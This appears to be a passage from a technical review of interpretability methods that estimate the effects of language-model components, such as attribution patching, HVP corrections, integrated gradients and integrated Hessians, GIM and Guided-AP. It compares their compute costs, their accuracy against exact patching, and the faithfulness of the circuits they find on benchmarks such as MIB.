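Zhang and Wang describe HVP as the only second-order correction that fits a typical research budget at this scale, at 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task. The upper end is about what exact patching would take. They also compare MS-HVP with passes shared across heads to integrated gradients with a separate path for each head. With separate paths, MS-HVP with five steps would need 10,240 backward passes per prompt, the same number as the integrated gradients they rule out. MS-HVP is practical only when the heads share passes, but integrated gradients with shared passes need only ten forward and ten backward passes.

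### How many steps are enough?

A program replaces the integral with an average over S points, and too few points give a wrong score even when the method is exact in theory. For example, the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises until x = 1 and then stays flat. Sundararajan and colleagues evaluate the slope at the right end of each step, so five steps between 0 and 2 give this function a score of 0.8 instead of 1.

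The third step runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Half of it lies on the rising part, but the rule omits that half because it uses the slope at 1.2 for the whole step. Using the slope at the left end of each step instead counts the whole third step as rising and gives a score of 1.2. Either way, the error comes from the one step that contains the kink, so it shrinks only in proportion to the step size. Right-end scores are 0.9 with 20 steps, 0.98 with 100 and 0.993 with 300.

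For smooth functions, evaluating the slope at the middle of each step is much more accurate than evaluating it at either end. If the slope rises at a constant rate within a step, the left end underestimates its average and the right end overestimates it, but the midpoint gives it exactly. The remaining error comes from the bend in the slope, and it falls with the square of the number of steps. For a³ between 1 and 2, an endpoint rule needs about 450 points to match the accuracy of five midpoints.

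Midpoints require no more passes than endpoints, but Hanna and colleagues' formula for EAP-IG uses the right end of each step. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses the same rule with ten steps to study how adding a vector to a model's activations makes it refuse requests or stop refusing them.

Midpoints lose their advantage at a kink. In the ReLU example, four midpoints give exactly 1, but five give 0.8 again because the middle one falls on the kink, where software sets the slope to 0.

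Recommended step counts differ widely between methods. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring integrated gradients within 5% of the integral. For a translation model, they used 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear.

Hanna and colleagues chose five steps for EAP-IG after trying between 2 and 50 on three tasks. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit for Greater-Than, meaning it did not reproduce the model's behaviour on its own. With three or more steps, faithfulness was similar and high, so they chose five to leave a margin. They suggest that so few steps are enough because the original and baseline prompts probably produce similar activations, unlike a photograph and a black image, and because finding a good circuit may not require an accurate integral.

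The completeness check for integrated gradients can't be used to choose a step count for EAP-IG, because EAP-IG's scores need not add up to the change in output however many steps it uses. The only test is to increase the number of steps and see whether the ranking or the circuit changes. This test has to be repeated for a new kind of task, particularly if the two prompts differ in more than one word.

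For MS-HVP, Zhang and Wang recommend five steps on smaller models, or ten when accuracy matters more than time, and a single step on models with 8 billion parameters or more.

### The cost of a full interaction matrix

Integrated Hessians produces a d×d matrix for d inputs. At each point on the path, it computes the gradient and then runs another backward pass for each row of the matrix. A 100 by 100 pixel image requires 10,000 of these passes per point, or 500,000 for 50 points.

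The number of passes grows with d, not d², because multiplying the Hessian by one input's shift gives that input's interactions with all the others. For the same reason, n Hessian-vector products are enough to measure the interactions among n components, although Zhang and Wang state that this would take on the order of n².

Grouping the inputs by word saves far more computation. DistilBERT represents each token by 768 numbers, so the matrix for a ten-token review has 7,680 rows. Janizek and colleagues add up the entries for each word anyway, so a program could multiply the Hessian by the whole shift of one word. That single product gives the word's summed interactions with every other word, and the review would need ten products per point instead of 7,680.

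Janizek and colleagues report that around 50 points are enough for most problems and that they never needed more than 300. They used 256 for the film reviews. Larger models and inputs with more features need more points.

The published formula for Integrated Hessians approximates the double integral on a square grid, again with right-end points, which uses the points inefficiently. For F = x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the correct entry for the pair is ¼. A 7 by 7 grid gives 0.33, and a 17 by 17 grid, with 289 points, still gives 0.28. The second derivative is constant here, so the whole error comes from evaluating the weight αβ at the upper corner of each cell. Evaluating it at the cell centres gives exactly ¼.

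Many grid points also coincide, because a point's position on the path depends only on the product αβ. The 7 by 7 grid contains just 25 different points. The single integral with the weight −t ln t avoids this repetition, and five midpoints already give 0.257.

### Smoother networks need fewer points

ReLU networks need softplus in place of each ReLU before integrated Hessians can detect their kinks, and the sharpness of the softplus affects the number of points. Call the sharpness β (the s in the softplus formula above). Janizek and colleagues consider a network with one layer, softplus(w·x), and d inputs. Their theorem says that the number of points k needed to keep the error below ε satisfies

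k ≤ O(dβ²/ε)

The O stands for a constant factor that depends on the weights and the length of the path. According to the bound, halving β reduces the number of points to a quarter. The corresponding bound for integrated gradients is O(dβ/ε), so halving β only halves the number of points.

The proof assumes a zero baseline, and along the path from it the second derivative only increases or only decreases. The true integral therefore lies between the left-end and right-end sums, so the error is at most the gap between them. This gap depends on how much the second derivative changes along the path. The second derivative's steepest rate of change is proportional to β², which explains the square.

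However, the argument's final inequality contains the factor (2k − 1)/k, which approaches 2 as k grows, so it doesn't show that the error shrinks. For a grid with k points along each side, the correct factor is (2k − 1)/k². The bound then shrinks as k grows, but the whole grid has k² points.

In another respect the bound is too pessimistic. The second derivative of softplus never exceeds β/4, so its total change along the path is at most proportional to β. The number of points therefore needs to grow only in proportion to β, not β². Intuitively, the points only have to be close enough together to sample the bump in the second derivative, whose width is proportional to 1/β.

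The theorem covers a single layer, so Janizek and colleagues tested deeper networks empirically. They used networks with random weights and 5 or 10 hidden layers of 50 units, and ten inputs with 100 features each. With a smaller β, the sum of the scores approached the change in output after fewer points, and the benefit was greater in the deeper network.

### How integrated Hessians compare with other interaction methods

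Janizek and colleagues also measured running times on a five-layer network with 128 units per layer. They computed all pairwise interactions for 1,000 inputs with 5, 50 or 500 features. Integrated Hessians were slower than the existing methods when there were few features, but with many features they were faster than all except the Hessian at the input, which uses only one point. The Shapley interaction index, estimated from 200 samples, would have taken about 1,000 hours with 500 features, and the researchers did not run it to completion.

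The pass counts explain this result. With 500 features, there are 124,750 pairs, and each sample for a pair requires four model outputs. At 200 samples per pair, each explained input requires about 100 million forward passes. Integrated Hessians with 50 points requires about 25,000 backward passes, and a GPU can compute the rows of the Hessian in parallel. Reusing the same forward passes for many pairs would narrow the gap.

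The test's results don't apply directly to language models. Its network is tiny, so a thousand rows fit on a GPU at once. In a large model, a single backward pass may occupy the whole GPU, so the rows have to run one at a time.

### Measured times

Zhang and Wang timed several batched methods on an L40S GPU with 100 examples. The table gives the seconds needed to score all edges.

| Method | GPT-2 small (32,491 edges) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (179,749 edges) |
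|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| EAP-IG, joint input path | 4.9 | not reported |
| HVP | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| MS-HVP, five steps | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| Selective HVP (estimated) | about 1.9 | about 6.0 |

The methods only partly explain the differences in running time. On GPT-2, five steps of MS-HVP took less time than one step of HVP, although they require five times as many passes. On Qwen, HVP took only 3% longer than EAP despite the second backward pass. Fixed overhead, such as preparing the model, probably accounts for much of these times. The order of the methods on GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence of their relative speed, and it doesn't favor HVP over integrated gradients.

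The estimate of 1.9 seconds for selective HVP is too low. Zhang and Wang assume that 7% of the edges on GPT-2 need correction, and adding 7% of HVP's extra time to EAP's time gives that figure. This leaves out the time to compute the reliability scores, which already require the full Hessian-vector product if computed exactly.

A few seconds hardly matter in this application, because testing the resulting circuits at ten sizes added 12 to 24 minutes, whichever method had produced the scores.

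Attribution patching took 0.4 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 small and 3.1 seconds on Pythia-2.8B. HVP took 1.1 and 8.9 seconds, just under three times as long. This implies that the heads shared one product, since 144 separate products would have taken far longer.

This ratio also affects comparisons at equal compute. Zhang and Wang count only backward passes, so five steps of MS-HVP and ten steps of integrated gradients both count as 10. If each HVP step takes about 2.8 times as long as a gradient, the five steps take about as long as 14 gradients.

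The GPU-hours for the largest models are harder to explain. If time scales with the number of parameters, the Pythia-2.8B timing implies that a batched product on Llama-3.1-8B should take about 25 seconds per prompt, or 1.4 hours for 200 prompts. The longest run took 28.7 hours, so it probably included separate products or the exact measurements. That run alone exceeds the 25 GPU-hours that Zhang and Wang report for all their experiments, so their total evidently leaves out the larger models.

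Integrated gradients is fast enough to use routinely on image classifiers. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports 1.586 milliseconds per step for ResNet101, an image network, on an A100 GPU, or about half a second for 300 steps. Guided integrated gradients took 31.7 milliseconds per step, 20 times as long, because each point on its path depends on the gradient at the previous point. Integrated gradients follows a straight line, whose points are known in advance, so a GPU can process many of them at once.

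### Memory

Activation patching needs the least memory. It never computes gradients, so a program can discard each layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them. Attribution patching and integrated gradients have to keep these results for the backward pass. HVP needs still more memory because its second backward pass differentiates the first, so the program must keep the intermediate results of both the forward pass and the first backward pass. A GPU that barely holds the model may have enough memory for activation patching but not for HVP.

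Scoring all edges in one backward pass takes extra memory, because the program has to store every sender's shift until the gradients reach the receivers. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,057 senders (the embeddings, 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs), and each outputs 4,096 numbers per token. At four bytes per number, the shifts take about 17 megabytes per token, or 1.7 gigabytes for a prompt of 100 tokens.

More integration points don't have to increase memory use. If the program processes them one after another, it can add each gradient to a running sum and free the memory used for intermediate results. The same applies to averaging over baselines. When Michiels and colleagues repeated their causal version of integrated gradients for many baselines, the attribution took about a hundred times as long, but peak memory stayed almost the same. Processing points in parallel is faster but uses more memory, since ten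 points at once need roughly ten times the memory for intermediate results.

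## How close do the estimates come to the exact effects?

In 2026, Zhang and Wang compared six kinds of estimate with the exact effects of attention heads across 14 combinations of model and task. The models had 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect-object identification, Greater-Than and factual completion, where the model finishes a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in".

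The main measure, the top-5 relative error, covers only the five heads with the largest exact effects. It is the average absolute error of a method's scores for these heads, divided by the range of the exact effects. If the exact effects run from −0.5 to 1.5 and the scores are off by 0.2 on average, the error is 10%.

The table shows eight of the 14 combinations, with errors in percent. MS-HVP used five steps, and integrated gradients used ten points on each head's isolated path.

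| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP | MS-HVP | Integrated gradients | Integrated Hessians | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 10.15 | 54.71 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 | 8.13 | 24.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run | not run | 30.56 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 22.22 | 34.07 |
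| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 37.25 | 41.35 |
| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 | 28.48 | 39.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 44.41 | 77.68 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 | 65.94 | 75.07 |

The corrections worked best in the first three rows. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps of MS-HVP removed 82% of attribution patching's error. On the indirect-object task with Pythia-410M, three or more steps avoided the overshoot seen with a single HVP step.

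The errors of integrated Hessians mostly fall about halfway between those of attribution patching and integrated gradients, as expected from the truncated version described earlier.

### Typical heads and important heads

One HVP step reduced the median error over all attention heads and prompts from 5.1% to 1.3% with GPT-2 and from 5.4% to 0.5% with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Zhang and Wang write that the step reduces the top-5 error by 72–90%, but their detailed results show that this range is for the median error. For the five most important heads, the error fell by only 4–62% on the tasks where the step helped, excluding a doubtful drop from 7.41% to 0.62% on Greater-Than with Gemma-2-2B. That task is listed in the same table as incompatible with Gemma's tokenizer.

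Larger changes to the network are harder to estimate. In GPT-2, the median error of attribution patching was 5% for single heads and 42% for the whole residual stream, and HVP reduced the latter to 14%. For sparse features, the linear estimates already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects. The error also depends on the replacement activations. For heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7% when the replacement activations came from a prompt with one random token, 16% when they came from an unrelated prompt, and 18% when they were zero.

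With compute matched at ten backward passes per head, MS-HVP and integrated gradients did not differ significantly in seven of nine comparisons. MS-HVP did better on the indirect-object task with GPT-2 and with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but by only 0.34 and 0.22 percentage points. The Qwen result (p = 0.041) would not be significant after correcting for nine comparisons. The largest difference, almost 10 points on Greater-Than with GPT-2, was not statistically significant.

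A better estimate matters most when it changes which heads a researcher looks at. On the indirect-object task, HVP moves head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 (L4H11) from rank 27 under attribution patching to rank 12, closer to its true rank of 7. Zhang and Wang report that HVP recovers all of the top 15, 20 and 26 heads, whereas attribution patching recovers 93%, 95% and 96%. Attribution patching therefore misses one head at each cutoff, which must be L4H11, so the improvement at all three cutoffs comes from that head alone. Over all 144 heads, the rank correlation with the exact effects barely changes, from 0.568 with attribution patching to 0.567 with HVP.

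### An error that more steps do not remove

Integrated gradients on an isolated path had an error below 7% on only three of the nine tasks where Zhang and Wang ran it, all of them indirect-object tasks. On the other six, the error ranged from 17% to 64%, even though this version should converge to the exact effect and Zhang and Wang call it the "accuracy ceiling".

An error of 64% is very large on this scale. For example, if the five largest effects were 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the smallest effect of any head were 0, a method that gave every head a score of zero would have an error of 60%.

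Using too few integration points can't be the main reason for the error. On the indirect-object task with Pythia-410M, the error rose from 17.26% with 10 points to 18.47% with 35. MS-HVP, which approximates the same integral differently, had an error within one percentage point of integrated gradients' error on seven of the nine tasks. Both methods seem to converge, but to a value other than the measured effect. Zhang and Wang do not explain the gap.

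One possible cause of the gap is a mismatch in direction. The paper's introduction describes putting original activations into a run on the altered prompt, but its definitions describe the reverse. If the program measured the exact effects in one direction and integrated in the other, the estimates would differ from the exact effects no matter how many integration points it used, as they do for the AND gate.

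Random replacement tokens could also explain the large errors, since five of the six tasks with such errors use them. If the program drew a new token for each method, the estimate and the measurement would be for different shifts. These differences would partly average out over many prompts, which fits the rankings. On factual completion with Gemma-2-2B, attribution patching found the right five heads after averaging over prompts, but only 47% of them on individual prompts. However, the linear estimate's errors could produce the same pattern, and random tokens can't explain the Pythia result on the indirect-object task, because that task swaps names instead.

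Rounding is a third possible explanation, because parts of the computation ran at reduced numerical precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart, so rounding a log-probability near −5 could hide an effect of 0.01. But this seems unlikely for GPT-2, because the median gap between exact and HVP-corrected effects was 0.00002 in another experiment on that model.

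Later experiments suggest the theory is sound. Zhang and colleagues ran Gemma-2-9B in 32-bit precision, applied isolated-path integrated gradients to 256 neurons in a layer, and kept the linear estimates for the rest. The total error was the same with four points as with eight. It was within 0.04 percentage points of the error they got when they spent a few seconds exactly measuring the neurons with the largest estimates. The gap in the earlier comparison therefore probably comes from how the program computed or measured the effects.

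Where integrated gradients has a large error, the row is weak evidence about the other methods too until someone finds the cause. For example, Zhang and Wang conclude from the Pythia indirect-object task that MS-HVP is more accurate than integrated gradients (18.03% error versus 18.47%) and uses 3.5 times less compute. But if both errors consist mostly of an unexplained gap, MS-HVP may not be the better approximation.

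### AtP* and hidden components

AtP*, by Kramár and colleagues, combines the two fixes described earlier. It recomputes saturated attention weights, and it blocks one layer at a time in the backward pass to reveal components whose effects nearly cancel.

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched components in order of their estimated effects and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest exact effects. They did not measure how accurate the estimates were. Plain attribution patching did better than the alternatives that don't use gradients, such as patching components in groups, and AtP* missed even fewer important components.

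In an example with Pythia-12B, recomputing the weights produced most of the improvement for attention components. Blocking layers helped with a few neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. Two of the three most improved neurons had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

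Cancellation depends on the prompt, so blocking layers helps less when researchers average over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full method for a single pair of prompts. For averages, they recommend only the recomputed weights for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

They also provide a test for important components that the estimates may have missed. The test patches random subsets of components and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with the average effect of those that don't. The difference estimates that component's effect, and a statistical test gives an upper limit on the effects of any missed components. Interactions between components bias the estimate. If components interact only in pairs and each enters a subset with probability p, the bias is p times the sum of the component's interactions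 with all the others.

In a separate test by Zhang and Wang on Pythia-410M, AtP* lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while HVP lowered it to 1.0%. For neurons patched before their activation function, AtP* lowered the error only from 35.2% to 33.8%, while HVP lowered it to 11.7%. These results are weak evidence about the original AtP*, because Zhang and Wang describe the method differently. Besides the softmax differences noted earlier, they describe the second fix as suppressing gradients from components whose activation moves into a different region, whereas the original blocks one layer at a time.

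### GIM and redundant attention

The softmax can also hide a token's importance when another token carries the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair. Suppose a head gives weights of ½, ½ and 0 to three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the first token's attention score (its input to the softmax) moves its weight to the second token, and the output remains 1. The output falls to 0 only if we remove both scores, so the head contains an OR gate.

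The gradient misses the importance of these scores as well. If sⱼ is the attention weight of token j and gⱼ is the slope of the output with respect to that weight, the gradient for token j's attention score is

sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Tokens with the same value have the same slope, so their difference is zero. Only tokens with other values contribute to the sum, and those have little weight. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 in the example, the gradient for the first score is 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01.

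Gradient interaction modifications (GIM), the method of Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass in three places:

- **Softmax:** GIM computes the gradient at a higher temperature, which spreads attention more evenly. At a temperature of 2, the weights in the example become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the gradient doubles to about 0.02.
- **Normalization layers:** These layers rescale the remaining signal when a component shrinks, which partly hides the loss. GIM treats the scaling factor as a constant.
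- **Products:** GIM halves the gradient where the model multiplies two activations, such as a query and a key.

The halving corrects a form of double counting. Suppose a query is 4x, a key is 5x, and x falls from 3 to 0. Their product falls by 180, but the linear estimate gives a fall of 360 because it counts x once through the query and once through the key. Halving gives the right answer here. But if x affects only the query, the linear estimate is already correct, and halving makes it wrong. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse for single components, because a component may affect the two factors unequally.

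The GIM paper reports self-repair in every input examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. It also describes tests on seven language models that removed the words with the highest scores and measured the effect on the prediction. GIM did better than integrated gradients in nearly all cases, and also did well at finding circuits. Leaving out GIM's softmax change often made little difference to the word scores, whereas leaving out the halving usually made them much worse. Much of GIM's advantage on this test therefore comes from the halving, which has nothing to do with self-repair.

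GIM estimated the effects of single heads poorly. Its top-5 error was significantly higher than attribution patching's on 12 of the 13 tasks where Zhang and Wang tested it. It also recovered fewer of the most important heads in 17 of 18 comparisons. Part of the reason is that GIM is designed to estimate what happens when several attention scores change together. For redundant scores, that joint effect is large even though each exact effect is small.

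GIM did better in the separate test on Pythia-410M, where its error for heads was 2.6%, against 4.4% for attribution patching. That test gave no extra weight to the most important heads, so GIM may improve the scores of typical heads while distorting those of the most important ones. Zhang and Wang describe only GIM's softmax change, so it is also unclear whether their version halved any gradients.

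### Guided-AP and learning from exact measurements

Guided-AP, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in October 2026, spends a limited number of exact measurements in two ways. Some replace the estimates of important components, and others show how to correct the components that remain unmeasured. For a single prompt and one layer of neurons, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the linear estimate for every neuron.
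2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and draw eight neurons at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 neurons and find the median of their errors, meaning the exact effect minus the linear estimate.
4. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Use the exact effects for the 256 measured neurons and add the median error to every other estimate.

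Shifting all the estimates on a prompt by their median error works when most of the errors have the same sign. A few large errors affect the median less than the mean. If five errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the median is 0.02 and the mean is 0.096. Shifting all five estimates by the mean would make four of them worse.

The table shows results for the indirect-object task on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. Here the error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects. HVP, MS-HVP and integrated gradients corrected the estimates for 256 neurons and kept the linear estimates for the others.

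| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| HVP | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| MS-HVP, five steps | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients, isolated paths, eight points | 1.313% | 147.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

Integrated gradients took longer on 256 neurons than patching took on all 14,336. Guided-AP had the lowest error of the estimation methods because it also improved the estimates for neurons it did not measure. On three tasks with Gemma-2-9B, it lowered the mean absolute error by 17–26% compared with spending the same time patching the neurons with the largest estimates. The reduction was 11–24% with Qwen3-14B and 14–18% with Qwen3-32B.

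The median error has to come from a random sample of neurons. When Zhang and colleagues took it from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings. Large estimates have unusual errors, which are a poor guide to the errors of the other estimates.

The practical gain is smaller than it looks from these percentages, because attribution patching was already off by only about 1.5% in total, and both Guided-AP and patching the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The remaining errors are small enough for rounding to affect the measured improvement. When the researchers scored the same estimates against 64-bit measurements, the improvement on the indirect-object task fell from 17.4% to 10.1%. It rose back to 16.3% when they also used 64-bit measurements to compute the correction, so rounding does not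 explain most of the shared error.

A second version of Guided-AP corrects for errors that recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts and calculated the average error of the linear estimates for each measured head. They then added this average to the head's mean linear estimate over 100 new prompts, on which they made no exact measurements. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% with Qwen3-8B and 79% with Qwen2.5-7B. Using the 1,600 measured effects directly as averages gave 6 to 15 times more error than the correction in all six combinations of model and task. A few measurements can be enough to estimate a head's typical error but too few to determine its average effect.

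On the indirect-object task with Qwen2.5-7B, however, the correction increased the error by 52%. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 leaves one of 0.15. The program had measured heads mainly on prompts where their linear estimates were large, so the errors on those prompts may not have been typical. Measuring each head on a random sample of prompts would avoid this bias.

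The recurring errors can also guide which heads to patch on each new prompt, but the results were mixed. With 16 measurements per prompt, this reduced the error on the indirect-object task by 12% with Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with patching the largest estimates for the same projected computing time over 10,000 prompts. Correcting average effects would justify the time spent on initial measurements sooner, after about 500 to 2,700 prompts in the cases where it helped. For shorter analyses, patching more heads was a better use of the time.

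## Do better component scores find better circuits?

Researchers measure a component's exact effect by replacing only that component and leaving the rest of the run intact. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that should carry out a behaviour without the rest, so researchers test it by replacing everything outside it at once. A method can therefore estimate every exact effect well and still choose a poor circuit.

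### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to build a circuit is to rank all edges by score and keep the top n. The kept edges may not form a route from the prompt to the output, though, because an edge can start at a component that receives nothing from the rest of the circuit. Hanna and colleagues delete such dead ends, and they reduce their number with a greedy search:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the output.
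2. Look at all unused edges that lead into the circuit, and add the one with the highest absolute score.
3. Add the component that this edge comes from.
4. Repeat until the circuit has n edges.

Every component in the result leads to the output, although some may still lack a connection to the prompt.

Ranking components by absolute score keeps those that work against the right answer, because they also have strong effects. Ranking by signed score leaves them out, which tends to produce a circuit that performs the task better than one chosen by absolute score.

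To test a circuit, we run the model on the original prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its sender's output from the baseline prompt. The components recompute their outputs from these partly replaced inputs. Faithfulness compares the resulting metric with two reference runs:

f = (M(circuit) − M(empty circuit)) / (M(full model) − M(empty circuit))

The empty circuit has every edge replaced, so running it is equivalent to running the model on the baseline prompt. In Hanna and colleagues' version of the indirect-object task, the baseline prompt has a third name in place of the second "John". GPT-2 small averages a logit difference of 3.80 on the original prompts and 0.03 on the baseline prompts, so a circuit that reaches 3.05 has a faithfulness of 0.80. A value above 1 means that the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right answer is larger than the full model's.

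### Six tasks on GPT-2 small

Much of EAP-IG's reputation comes from an experiment in which Hanna and colleagues compared it with plain EAP and with exact activation patching of every edge. They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges for six tasks, and up to 2,000 where no smaller circuit was faithful.

| Task | Example | EAP-IG against EAP | EAP-IG against activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" | Similar, both level off at about 0.6 | Much worse, as patching soon exceeds 0.8 |
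| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Similar | Somewhat worse up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | "…from the year 1741 to the year 17" | About 0.1 higher for small circuits | No clear winner |
| Capital to country | "Tirana, the capital of" | At least 0.2 higher at every size | No clear winner |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | Far higher, as EAP fails below 1,000 edges | Both avoid EAP's failure |
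| Word categories | "diamonds, and other" | Far higher, with a growing gap | Better with KL divergence as the metric |

EAP failed on subject-verb agreement largely because it gave too low a score to a single edge, the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which is essential for this task. Many heads in EAP's circuits also had no input, and removing the dead ends from the circuits with 100 and 200 edges left nothing.

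EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the exact effects than EAP's did, with a Pearson correlation above 0.8 on every task, but its advantage didn't come from a smaller total error. Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few edges with large effects. EAP did better on Kendall's rank correlation, which counts every pair of edges equally, but most of the 32,491 edges never enter a small circuit, so their order hardly matters. Among the top 50 edges or so, EAP-IG agreed more closely with activation patching.

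The integral may contribute less than the name suggests. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging two gradients, one from each prompt, with no mixtures in between. EAP-IG beat this shortcut only on subject-verb agreement. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding a gradient computed at a different input, since the metric may be flat at the original prompt.

On GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better than EAP wherever the two differed visibly. Activation patching took too much computation to include for these larger models, so the experiment doesn't show how far either method falls short of exact scores on them.

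### Overlap with a known circuit

Earlier researchers often judged a method by how many components its circuit shared with one worked out by hand, which can be badly misleading. On the indirect-object task, the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the known circuit's components had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still lack a connection they depend on. Overlap also gives vital and marginal components equal weight.

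Hanna and colleagues found the same problem when they ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86 for components), mainly because circuits with almost nothing in common don't work on each other's tasks. Moderate overlap predicted little about faithfulness. The circuits for word categories and for capitals had an overlap of 0.58 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). The word-category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit achieved only 0.2 on word categories, a difference that no symmetric measure of overlap can account for.

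### CPR and CMD

Faithfulness depends on the size of the circuit, and a researcher who reports one size can choose a favourable one. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore combines ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. With k as the share of edges in the circuit, its two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best. If faithfulness is 0.5 for the smaller half of circuit sizes and 1.5 for the larger half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5.

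For CPR, the benchmark ranks edges by signed score, which suits a search for components that support the behaviour. For CMD, it ranks them by absolute score, which suits a search for everything that affects the behaviour. The same scores therefore usually give two different series of circuits.

CPR has two flaws, according to Arora and colleagues, who developed the Matryoshka method described below. The logit difference has no upper limit, so faithfulness far above 1 at some sizes can make up for poor faithfulness at others. The integral also favors large circuits, giving half its weight to circuits with more than 50% of the edges and only 1% to circuits with at most 1% of them, although small circuits are the ones that people can study. A random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 over the second half of the range. CMD avoids the first flaw but shares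 the second.

Arora and colleagues instead propose compactness, which is how often a circuit ranks the right answer above the alternative, averaged over the logarithm of the circuit's size. The range from 0.1% to 1% of the edges therefore counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%, and favoring the right answer by a larger margin doesn't raise the score.

### EAP-IG on the benchmark

The benchmark includes two versions of EAP-IG, one that interpolates the input embeddings and one that interpolates activations layer by layer. Its tasks include arithmetic, questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC).

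| Model and task | CPR: EAP | CPR: inputs | CPR: activations | CMD: EAP | CMD: inputs | CMD: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
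| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, colours | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B, colours | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, colours | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, easy science | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
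| Llama-3.1-8B, hard science | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The input version had a higher CPR than plain EAP in all 11 rows, and it beat or tied the slower activation version in all but one. On CMD, it did better than EAP in four rows, worse in three, and the same to two decimals in the rest. Its average CMD is slightly better than EAP's, but only because of the indirect-object task with Qwen. *MIB* concludes that the input version performs best on average by both measures, though its lead on CMD is narrow.

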